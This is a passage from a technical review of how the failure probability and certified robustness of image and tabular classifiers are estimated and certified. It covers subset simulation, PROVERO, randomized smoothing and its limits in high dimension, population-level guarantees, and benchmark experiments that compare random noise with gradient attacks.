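Suppose only 1 in 100,000 initial draws can lead to the main failure region. With 10,000 samples, about 10% of runs include such a draw. In those runs it makes up 1 in 10,000 of the sample, so they overestimate the region's contribution about tenfold. The other 90% of runs miss the region entirely. The average over many runs could be correct, but a tester who does one run will most likely report a model as safer than it is. Agreement between several independent runs is weak reassurance, because five runs would all miss the region more than half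 the time.

### Isolated failure regions

When failures lie in separate regions, a chain of small steps usually cannot cross from one to another at the higher levels, so the samples reach only the regions that some of the early survivors were moving towards. Even with perfect moves, only about 150 of 10,000 initial draws have any descendants left after twelve levels. This loss matters only if the moves mix badly, because the samples then still depend on their ancestors' positions, and the test has in effect explored from 150 starting points instead of 10,000.

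Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a two-dimensional problem with four equally likely failure regions, using 500 samples per level. Only 9 runs found all four regions, while 29 found three, 11 found two and 1 found a single region. Breitung warns that losing regions could lead to systematic underestimates of p. It should not do so in this example, because the four regions are mirror images. The chance of going from one level to the next is the same in each, so a run that has lost three of them still multiplies the right fractions. Losing regions distorts the estimate when the regions differ, for example when the one that looked least promising at first contains most of the failures. Even in this example, though, 41 of the 50 runs would have given an incomplete list of the ways in which the system fails.

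In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) propose choosing the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions from the centre. This addresses the loss of regions, and they illustrate it with numerical examples. With 3,072 features, however, no practical number of samples can cover the possible directions, so the approach would need a way to identify which ones matter.

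### Learning the score from examples

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid hand-made scores in *SCARCE*. They use a neural network to convert each input into a shorter list of numbers, in which known failures and known passes form separate groups, and score new inputs by their closeness to the failures. On 100 MNIST images, plain sampling with a million draws per image gave an average failure probability of 4.0 × 10^−3. The learned scores gave almost exactly the same result, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 9.6 × 10^−3. The conventional method also reported failures for 70 images where plain sampling found none.

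The improvement in accuracy is large, but these failures are not rare. Plain Monte Carlo would measure a probability of 0.4% to within 10% in about 25,000 draws, while the learned methods used between 660,000 and 715,000 queries. The score also has to be trained on known failures, so it might be low for a new kind of failure that looks nothing like them.

Wang, Dong and colleagues prove a guarantee that remains valid if the tester stops at any level. With 95% confidence, the estimate is never more than 20 times the true probability of reaching that level. This holds because the ratio of the estimate to the true probability averages at most 1, so it cannot often be large. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which result from missing a failure region and are the errors a safety test most needs to rule out.

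### Too rare to see

If a model has no failures, the basic algorithm never ends, because the level keeps rising towards zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a minimum, and report p as zero. Stopping there is sound because the estimate can only fall, so any later value would also be below the minimum. However, a result of zero does not distinguish a model with no failures from one with very rare failures. The stopping rule also cannot correct an estimate that is too low because the samples moved towards the wrong region.

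The choice of minimum affects comparisons between models. Huang, Zhao and colleagues stopped at e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, and reported the average logarithm of the probability over 100 images. For one kind of changed explanation on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, three of the five training methods averaged exactly −100. Every run for those three had reached the minimum, so the test could not rank them against each other.

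Webb and colleagues used a much lower minimum of e^−250, about 10^−109, to follow a network during training to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A yes-or-no verifier would have revealed little because it ran out of memory for larger changes. The estimates of p showed that the training also helped against changes of 0.2, but that robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

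Even a minimum of 10^−109 is far from proof that no failure exists. If each of 784 pixels can take 51 shades of grey, there are about 10^1339 possible images around the original. With a failure probability just below the minimum, the network could still fail on about 10^1230 of them.

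## Statistical guarantees computed from random samples

Splitting can estimate very small probabilities, but its error rates hold only if the Markov chain mixes well, which is hard to check. Independent draws have error rates that hold for any model, though they can't estimate probabilities as small. Testers use independent draws to certify that the failure probability p near one input is below a limit, that no change within some radius of an input can alter the output, or that few inputs in a population are fragile. In each case, the number of draws can stay the same as the number of features grows, but higher dimension can still weaken the result by shrinking the certified radius, or make individual inputs harder to check.

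### A limit on the failure probability

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that tests whether p is below a threshold θ. It only needs to draw perturbations and run the model. The tester chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η. Between those values, either answer is acceptable, so a "yes" rules out only a p above θ + η. In one of the paper's settings, θ is 0.0001 and η is 0.001, so p could be eleven times θ even after a "yes".

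The building block is a test that separates two values, θ₁ and a larger θ₂. It draws N perturbations and compares the failing fraction with a cut-off between the two values. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far an observed fraction is likely to stray from the true probability, gives the number of draws:

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)².

Values that are far apart need few draws, so PROVERO tries wide intervals before narrow ones:

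1. Test an interval below the threshold, at first from 0 to θ. If the failing fraction is low enough, stop and return "yes".
2. Test an interval above it, at first from θ + η to 1. If the failing fraction is high enough, stop and return "no".
3. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold fixed, and repeat.
4. Once neither interval is wider than η, test θ against θ + η directly.

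PROVERO divides the allowed error rate, δ, among its tests so that the chance of any mistake is at most δ. If p is 0.3, θ is 0.1, η is 0.001 and δ is 1%, it returns "no" after 4,246 draws. Baluta and colleagues' baseline, which estimates p to the required accuracy wherever the threshold lies, takes 55 million.

In the formula, the number of draws depends on the threshold θ but not on the number of features d. With η equal to θ and δ at 1%, one direct test takes about 64/θ draws, or 64,000 for a threshold of one in a thousand and 64 million for one in a million. Last Particle needs far fewer runs for very small thresholds, but it relies on its Markov chain mixing.

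Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks for MNIST digits and five large networks for ImageNet photographs. With θ at 0.0001 and η at 0.001, the MNIST tests took 80,424 draws on average, 687 times fewer than the baseline. Most of this saving arises because the baseline doesn't make use of the threshold being small. By the formula above, a single test of θ against θ + η takes about 19,000 draws. The median run took 83,121, almost exactly the number needed to go through every interval without stopping early. For most images, then, the adaptive search used about four times as many draws as one direct test would have. Adaptive intervals can save many draws when p is far above the threshold, or when η is much smaller than θ and p is far below it.

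On the same networks, the formal verification tool ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST images once the noise could change each pixel by more than 0.05. PROVERO returned an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN could not decide. However, the two tools certify different things, as do Last Particle and DeepPoly.

Another experiment shows that the two kinds of certificate can cover very different radii. PixelDP, a randomised network, computes a radius for each image within which it should have no failures. PROVERO returned "yes" at five times that radius, with θ and η both at 1%. Baluta and colleagues report this as fewer than 1% failures, but with the tolerance included, the result guarantees only that p is at most 2%. Failures could well exist within the larger radius, and a deliberate search might find them.

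They also propose a score called adversarial hardness, the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still returns "yes" for a threshold of 0.001. Across the networks, its correlation with the smallest failing perturbation found by two gradient-based attacks averaged about 0.85. For Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, the correlation was only 0.58 for one attack and 0.49 for the other. The score may therefore help rank images by fragility without access to the model's internals, but it is not a safe radius, because random noise can miss failures at much smaller perturbations.

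### Turning votes into a radius

Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the tester is free to change the model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces a classifier with a new one built from it. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs the original classifier on the copies, and returns the most common class.

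The vote is stable because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. However erratic the original classifier is, the vote shares can change only gradually. They change fastest if the original classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. As before, a flat boundary at distance e gives a failure probability of 1 − Φ(e/σ), and solving for the distance gives the certified radius. If the winning class has a share a of the vote, no shift shorter than

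R = σ Φ⁻¹(a)

can bring its share down to one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the best possible radius for a method that knows only that the winner's share is at least a. For any longer shift, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier. The original network may still fail right next to the input.

In practice the tester has to estimate a. Cohen and colleagues take 100 votes to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on its share. If the limit is one half or less, the method gives no certificate. If all 100,000 votes agree, the reasoning behind the 3/N bound gives a lower limit on a of 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and so a radius of 3.81σ. The paper rounds this to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 votes.

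| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

Extra votes therefore enlarge the radius very slowly, even in the best case, when all votes agree. If the winner's true share is 99%, the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ however many votes are taken, and 100,000 votes already give about 2.29σ.

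A much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and noise of σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 67% of images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and right with a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%. A perturbation of length 1 could change a thousand pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

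### Limits on the change to each feature

The formula for R does not contain d, but R is a Euclidean length, and many security tests instead limit the largest change to any single feature. Changing every feature by c produces a perturbation of length c√d, so a radius R covers changes of up to R/√d per feature. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 unanimous votes, this per-feature limit is 4.4 brightness levels for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers it is 0.6 levels, so the certificate does not cover a change of one level in every pixel.

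A common standard in computer vision allows each pixel to change by up to 8 intensity levels. Certifying robustness to such changes on ImageNet with 100,000 unanimous votes would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. CIFAR-10 would require σ = 0.46.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a different noise distribution might suit other limits better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for this limit, no independent, identically distributed noise does much better. Their proof considers a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the features. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each feature, it has standard deviation σ√d in the sum, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who moves every feature by c moves the sum by cd. A change of around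 σ/√d per feature is therefore enough to overturn the vote. If the winner has share a (at least one half) and the runner-up has share b, the largest change that any certificate can cover satisfies

c ≤ σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − a) + 1/√b).

The theorem requires symmetric noise with a continuous distribution. For noise drawn uniformly between −h and h, Kumar and colleagues prove a stricter limit of 2h/d, which shrinks even faster as the number of features, d, grows.

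Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the result to every noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between features. Suppose the noise has to certify a change of c per feature for every possible base classifier, whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than m. They prove that the average variance per feature must then be at least

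c² d (1 − m) / (800 m²).

For 8 brightness levels and a lead of 50 percentage points, this implies a standard deviation of at least 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for ImageNet. The required standard deviation may be higher, since they did not try to optimise the constant 800. They conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by √d is almost optimal.

Collecting more votes cannot overcome these limits, which apply even if the tester knows the vote shares exactly. More information about the classifier might help. Kumar and colleagues note that a method using more than the top two vote shares could in theory certify a larger radius. The theorems also cover the worst possible base classifier, so a particular network may be much more stable than its certificate guarantees.

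### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, arguing that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and averaging them reduces the noise. An image enlarged to four times as many pixels could then tolerate twice the σ. If σ grows in proportion to √d and the vote shares stay the same, the certified change per feature does not shrink.

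Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 16 and 8 and retraining the networks. At σ = 0.12, the certified change per pixel was larger at higher resolution, as the argument predicts. Votes were more consistent on the larger images, which more than offset the factor of √d.

However, people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but their certified Euclidean radius at σ = 0.25 was not substantially larger, so the certified change per pixel was nearly seven times smaller. This comparison is more relevant to practice than the one with enlarged images, although the two datasets also differ in number of classes and task difficulty.

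A later paper, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), argues that even the Euclidean radius R shrinks as the dimension d grows. It cites a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues, which limits R to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of the noise roughly equal to the winning class's share of the predictions. But the radius of that ball also depends on d. With Gaussian noise of fixed σ per feature, nearly all perturbations have length close to σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ. The bound shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, the same assumption that made random crossings of a flat boundary exponentially rare.

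### Guarantees for a population of inputs

PROVERO and randomized smoothing certify one input at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, set out to describe a model's robustness over all the inputs it is likely to receive. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw inputs at random from the data distribution.
2. Record the model's confidence in its prediction for each input.
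3. Use a robustness oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from an input to its nearest failure.
4. For each confidence level, report the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least that confidence.

The result is a curve of distance against model confidence. In the main setting, the theorem gives 99% statistical confidence that, for all model confidence levels in the covered range at once, fewer than 1% of inputs with at least that level of model confidence are closer to a failure than the curve indicates.

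The method does not depend on d because it reduces each input to two numbers, its confidence and its distance to failure. When inputs are plotted on a plane by these numbers, the counterexamples to a claim of the form "inputs with confidence at least κ are at least ρ from failure" are the points in the quadrant where confidence is at least κ and distance is below ρ. A set of points is an epsilon-net if it contains a point in every such quadrant that has probability at least ε. So if the sample is an epsilon-net and contains no counterexamples to a claim, the probability of a counterexample is below ε.

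There are infinitely many quadrants, so it is not obvious that one finite sample can hit all the likely ones. It can because quadrants are a simple family of shapes. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this simplicity as the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. For these quadrants it is 2. No three points work, because a quadrant that contains both the least confident point and the point farthest from failure contains all of them. For a family with VC dimension v, a random sample of size s is an epsilon-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

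s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × [ln(1/δ) + v ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.5%, this gives 989,534 inputs. The other half of the 1% error allowance covers the estimated distribution of confidence. If the tester chose a single pair of κ and ρ in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough to show that that pair's quadrant has probability below ε. Covering all pairs at once takes about 19 times as many.

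*Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) applies the same principle to other kinds of specification and shows that the sample size depends only on the VC dimension of the family. The number of features would matter again if the specifications referred to the features. For example, the family of regions on one side of a flat surface in d dimensions has VC dimension d + 1. With 3,072 features and the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 2 billion inputs. This is a large increase, but the sample size grows only slightly faster than linearly in d, whereas the number of points needed to cover the input space grows exponentially.

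### What the population guarantee leaves uncovered

The 1% is ε divided by the smallest fraction of inputs that a confidence level must include, which Blohm and colleagues also set to 1%. Higher confidence levels include too few inputs to receive this guarantee. With an allowance for sampling error, the curve stops at the level exceeded by about 1.3% of the sample. The theorem still limits how common fragile inputs are overall, but most predictions above that level could be fragile.

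The guarantee also depends on drawing inputs from the right distribution. If the sampling distribution and the real one can differ by up to Λ in the probability of any event, the limit of 1% becomes

(0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ).

A difference of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit to 12%, and a difference of half a percentage point removes the guarantee. In their experiments, Blohm and colleagues had to approximate the data distribution by adding Gaussian noise to held-out images. Cohen and colleagues point out that moderately noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones in high dimension, so Λ could be close to 1 for the images themselves. But the theorem only requires the pairs of confidence and distance to have similar distributions, which is much more plausible but harder to establish in advance.

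They therefore checked the curves on 10,000 unseen test images, in 230 trials with 40 networks. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials and inconsistent in 19, or 8%, whereas the theorem allows 1%. Most of these failures may come from the approximated distribution; for one MNIST network, five of its six failures occurred with the same split of the data. The check is also noisy, because only about 130 test images are as confident as the top of the covered range, so two fragile ones are enough to exceed 1%. The worst observed share of fragile images was 1.7%, so the curves described unseen images quite well even where the strict guarantee did not hold.

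Even a valid guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random. If 1% of images are fragile, an attacker who can choose which image to alter could pick one of them.

### Whether the oracle carries the dimension

The sample size does not depend on d, partly because the oracle handles the difficult step of finding the nearest failure to each sampled input in d-dimensional space. Random sampling would not work as the oracle for many models, because with thousands of features it may almost never hit a failure.

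Blohm and colleagues used two practical oracles. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), is an attack that follows the model's gradient in small steps until the label changes. It works well with many features but may miss the nearest failure. The distance it returns is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, and a curve built from PGD certifies only how far this attack must move an input to change its label. The second, auto_LiRPA, computes limits on the network's outputs and returns a distance within which no failure can exist. That distance may be much too short, but the resulting curve is a real lower bound. auto_LiRPA was also so slow that they reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs, which weakened the guarantee from 1% to 5%.

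Their running times do not isolate the effect of dimension, because other factors also had large effects. With auto_LiRPA, the average time per MNIST image was 0.016 seconds for a network with 39,000 parameters and 0.46 seconds for one with 1.7 million, although both take 784 pixels as input. PGD took 30 times longer on a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 trained to resist attacks than on one trained ordinarily, probably because PGD needs more steps when failures are farther away. Exact verification is intractable in general, and they left the exact verifier Marabou out of the main experiments because it requires so much computation.

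The difficulty of high dimension therefore moves to the oracle, but the oracle need not take exponentially long. A gradient attack is manageable to compute but leaves the distance uncertain, while a fast verifier returns a guaranteed distance that may be too short to be useful.

A tester could also replace the distance with a failure probability. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, count an input as robust if its local failure probability is below a chosen limit, and estimate the share of robust inputs. By a standard inequality, about 26,500 inputs are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the number of features. But measuring every local probability by splitting would take about a century at 33 hours per input, as in the earlier example with p = 10^−12.

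Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore combine splitting with a faster approximation. They measure the mean and standard deviation of the model's score under noise, assume that the score follows a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that it exceeds zero. This assumption can be more accurate when there are many features, because a small perturbation changes the score by roughly the sum of d small contributions, one from each feature. But a normal distribution that fits most of the scores can be badly wrong about one-in-a-billion events, so they use splitting to calibrate the approximation.

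## Experiments on classifiers: random noise against deliberate search

If a trained network had flat failure boundaries, random noise of limited total length would almost never make it fail, even where a much shorter deliberate change would. Sutton and colleagues measured both effects on image classifiers. They split CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photograph, into 45 two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network on each. They then tested the correctly classified images in two steps:

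1. Move the image along the gradient of the training loss, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortest move that produces a wrong label is the attack length.
2. If the attack worked, draw 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius is a fixed multiple of the attack length, and record whether any of them produces a wrong label.

They did the same with clothing images, German traffic signs, and two ready-made networks for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the results for test images. The figures for two-class problems are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes.

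| Images | Features | Attack works | Noise up to 2 times the attack length | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

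Noise twice as long as the attack hardly ever changed a label. The 0.17% for CIFAR-10 amounts to 3 images out of about 1,780. At ten times the attack length the results depend heavily on the classes, from 5% of images for deer and horses to 59% for dogs and trucks. (The paper's text says that the attack worked on 79.48% of CIFAR-10 test images on average, but the entries in its own table average about 90%.)

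These percentages count images on which at least one of 2,000 draws failed, so they are much higher than the failure probability p. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest perturbations caused an error, which puts p at about 4%. For one picture of an aeroplane, 4 of the 2,000 did, which puts p at about 0.2%. An image with that p will show at least one failure in 98% of such tests.

### Why noise finds more failures than a flat boundary allows

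The flat-boundary theorem predicts far lower rates. With 3,072 features, noise from a ball with a radius of ten attack lengths typically moves an image only 0.18 attack lengths towards the boundary. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found its nearest point, a draw would have to move the image 5.5 standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. The third column below gives the resulting chance that at least one of 2,000 draws fails.

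| Images and noise | Observed share of images | Expected with a flat boundary at the attack length | Distance at which a flat boundary fails half the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 times | 0.17% | below 10^−188 | 12% of the attack length |
| CIFAR-10, 5 times | 2.57% | 4 × 10^−26 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 times | 40.57% | 0.003% | 61% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50), 10 times | 2.5% | below 10^−325 | 9% |

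One explanation is that the attack overestimates the distance to the nearest failure. Sutton and colleagues point out that the attack length is only an upper bound on this distance, because they search in a single direction. The last column shows how large the overestimate would have to be. For CIFAR-10, this explanation works if the true distance is below about 61% of the attack length for two images in five, and below 31% for one in forty. That seems quite likely for such a simple attack. The spacing of the trial lengths also matters for the most fragile images, since the attack length can't be less than about 0.02 even if the boundary is much closer.

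Weak attacks do occur in practice. In the PRBench benchmark, Zhang and colleagues attacked a network trained using its worst results under random noise. Its accuracy was 33% after twenty steps of the PGD attack, but 0% after the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different objective.

For ImageNet, one image in forty would need a true distance of less than about a tenth of the attack length. This is harder to believe, although the attack may do worse when it has 999 wrong classes to choose from. Having many classes is not enough by itself to make the flat-boundary prediction fit the results, because 999 flat boundaries at the attack length would raise the chance of a failure by a factor of at most 999.

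The other explanation is that the boundary curves, and a slight curve is enough. Suppose the safe region is a ball with a radius of 50 attack lengths, and the image lies one attack length inside its surface. Near the image, the boundary looks almost flat. But noise ten attack lengths long is nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre to the image, so by Pythagoras it ends up √(49² + 10²) = 50.01 attack lengths from the centre, just outside the ball. About half of all draws then fail, in any high dimension. The boundary must bend towards the image in most directions, because a bend in only a few would have little effect on random noise.

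Noise this long may also reach parts of the boundary unrelated to the attack. The cat's longest perturbations changed each colour value by about 0.35 on average (root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sutton and colleagues did not clip the perturbed images to valid colours before classifying them. A stronger attack on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations. If it found failures at about 60% of the original distance, curvature would hardly be needed to explain the CIFAR-10 results.

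The experiments support the theorem's practical warning, because 2,000 random draws missed most of the failures found with one gradient, even when the noise was five times as long. But they do not support using the theorem's formula to predict p for a real network. At ten times the attack length, the share of images that failed was 16 times lower for ResNet50 on ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, whereas a flat boundary would have made it more than 300 orders of magnitude lower.

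### Flowers, radar and fog

Scher and Trügler worked with far fewer features and compared p with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their three models were:

- a random forest of ten small decision trees that separates two species in the Iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower
- a neural network that classifies radar returns in the Ionosphere dataset, using 32 continuous features
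- a neural network that predicts from 10 weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres.

The experiments on the flowers and the radar returns used 10,000 Gaussian perturbations per test input, at several noise levels. The two measures ranked the inputs differently. Their rankings agreed most closely at one noise level, which depends on the classifier, so a tester could not assume that real noise would be at that level.

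Scher and Trügler also replaced independent noise with noise that had randomly generated correlations between features. This changed the robustness estimates for Iris but hardly affected those for Ionosphere. Their method of generating correlations gives the noise variance in any fixed direction a relative spread of about √(2/d), which is 71% for 4 features and 25% for 32, so the random correlations average out as the number of features grows. Real correlations may not average out, as when a change in lighting brightens every pixel at once. The result therefore does not show that correlations matter less with more features.

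The fog study has the most realistic noise. Its weather data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that includes ten alternative versions of each hour. Scher and Trügler used the differences between these versions to estimate a separate covariance matrix for every prediction. The value of p was close to zero for many hours and never above 50%. A covariance matrix estimated from ten versions in the usual way allows variation in at most nine independent directions. At least one combination of the ten weather variables would then receive no noise, and the test could not detect a failure that depended on that combination alone.

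### What agreement between repeated runs shows

Scher and Trügler repeated each study 20 times to check that they had drawn enough samples. The robustness estimates from any two runs had a correlation above 0.999. This is good evidence that the runs agree about fragile inputs, but it gives almost no information about very small failure probabilities.

Suppose a test set has 100 inputs. For 20 of them, p is spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and for the other 80 it is one in a million. The estimates from two runs of 10,000 draws per input would have a correlation of about 0.9998. Yet in each run, about 79 of the 80 robust inputs would show no failures, so their estimates would be zero. If their true p were one in a billion, the correlation would be practically the same, because the 20 fragile inputs supply nearly all the variation.

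When no random draw around an input causes a failure, the tester can report the 3/N upper bound instead of zero. All such inputs still tie for first place in a ranking by estimated p, but a ranking by distance to an adversarial example separates them. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings may therefore come from the limited number of draws. This does not undermine Scher and Trügler's main conclusion, because their exact two-dimensional examples establish it without sampling.

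### Benchmarks with a hundred draws per image

PRBench is the largest comparison so far of training methods for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 models with 10 architectures, trained by 13 methods on 7 image datasets. Zhang and colleagues test each model with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise (which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise), using 100 draws per test image. The table shows some results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For correctly classified images, the noise columns give the average share of uniform perturbations that left the classification correct. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

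| Training | Accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 per value | Noise up to 0.1 per value | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR (attacks chosen to improve probabilistic robustness) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 44.0% |
| ALP (attacks, with a penalty for changed outputs) | 74.0% | 99.3% | 95.2% | 48.4% |

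With ordinary training, 38% of random perturbations of up to 0.1 per value, which have a total length of about 3.2, caused an error. In Sutton and colleagues' two-class networks, noise five times as long as the attack was usually about that long or longer, yet for the median pair of classes, 97% of attackable images were not misclassified in any of the 2,000 draws. Both experiments use the same photographs with the same 3,072 features, so the number of features alone does not determine how often random noise causes an error. The task, the network and its training matter a great deal.

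Training with noise made the ResNet-18 much more robust to noise but no more robust to attacks. Similarly, when Sutton and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.5 per value during training, the median share of attackable test images rose from 90% to 98%, and the median accuracy fell from 96% to 89%. Training against attacks improved both kinds of robustness but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from such results that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. But the two measures agree mainly on broad groups of models. All seven ResNet-18 networks trained on attacks beat the other three on both measures. Within those seven, the order is nearly reversed. The rank correlation between robustness to noise of up to 0.1 and robustness to AutoAttack is −0.86, counting only correctly classified images for both. For five versions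 of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, the same calculation gives 0.1. These are small groups with similar scores, so the exact correlations mean little, but they give no reason to expect that an attack-trained model that beats another on one measure will also beat it on the other.

A hundred draws per image are enough for these averages, which pool results from thousands of images, but too few for PRBench's other measure, the share of images whose p is at most a chosen limit. At the strictest limit, 1%, an image passes if at most one of its 100 draws fails. An image with a true p of 2% passes 40% of the time, and one with a true p of 3% passes 19%.

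*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) criticises such small samples and proposes an exact binomial test for each image. The test calculates how likely so few failures would be if p were exactly at the limit, and accepts the image only if that chance is small, rather than comparing the observed fraction with the limit. At a limit of 1% and an error rate of 5%, an image needs at least 299 draws to pass, and with exactly 299 it must have no failures.

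The exact test is an improvement, but Mu and Lim's example against a common approximation, the Agresti-Coull interval, is mistaken. With 2 failures in 30 draws, the lower end of the interval is 1.5%. They treat this as grounds for accepting that p is at most 1%, but it is evidence that p is above 1%. Applied correctly, the approximation would not lead them to accept the image either.

Mu and Lim then combine the results for single images into bounds on "tower robustness", the chance that the model correctly classifies a randomly perturbed, randomly chosen input. If 97% of images pass the test above, the bounds only place tower robustness between 87% and 100%. A tester could estimate it far more precisely by perturbing each of 10,000 images once. Tests of single images are still useful for finding which images are fragile.

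### Perturbations with few parameters

Most of the noise so far has changed every feature separately. Rotating an image also changes thousands of pixels, but a single number, the angle, determines all the changes, so a tester can search the whole range of angles. Testing angles from −10° to 10° in steps of 0.02° takes 1,001 runs and finds any failing range at least 0.02° wide. Adding brightness and blur, with 100 values for each of the three parameters, takes a million runs, or about 17 minutes at a thousand runs per second. Ten such parameters would take 10^20 runs.

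*PRoA* (2022), by Tianle Zhang, Wenjie Ruan and Jonathan Fieldsend, estimates the probability of failure under such functional perturbations, so called because a function with a few parameters produces them. Having few parameters lets the tester find where the failures are and whether any sizeable group of them exists within that family of changes, although it does not make a given failure probability p easier to estimate.

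Even a short list of perturbations produces many combinations. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to predict the results for combinations of three or four changes from tests with only one or two. Each type of change, such as blur or brightness, has six levels of severity from 0 (none) to 5. Three types therefore give 216 combinations: 1 with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Their method works as follows:

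1. Run the model on the test set under each of the 91 combinations with at most two changes. Stop a test early if the results have settled.
2. Train a random forest to predict from the severity levels whether the model will be correct.
3. Use the forest to predict the model's accuracy under the other 125 combinations.

If the changes acted independently, a model's accuracy under all of them would be the product of its accuracies under each. A model with 90% accuracy under scaling, 80% under contrast changes and 70% under blur would have about 50% under all three. The forest can also learn interactions between pairs, such as blur reducing accuracy more when contrast is low.

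Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task, and compared the predictions with complete tests of all the combinations. The method needed 60–80% fewer model runs, with an error of less than 7% in aggregate accuracy. Skipping the 125 combinations saved 58% of the runs, and early stopping accounts for the rest of the saving. The error matters most over the 27 combinations in which all three changes had a severity of at least 3, none of which were in the forest's training data. There it was larger, reaching 10.9 percentage points on the worst task.

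The saving grows quickly with the number of types of change. With 15 types, there are about 2,700 combinations of at most two changes and 470 billion in total. But Arif and colleagues checked their predictions only for combinations of up to four changes, and tests of pairs would not catch a model that fails only when an image is dark, blurred and tilted at the same time. TestifAI also predicts accuracy over a whole test set, where an error of a few percentage points is often acceptable. An error that large would make it useless for measuring a failure probability of 0.1% near one input.

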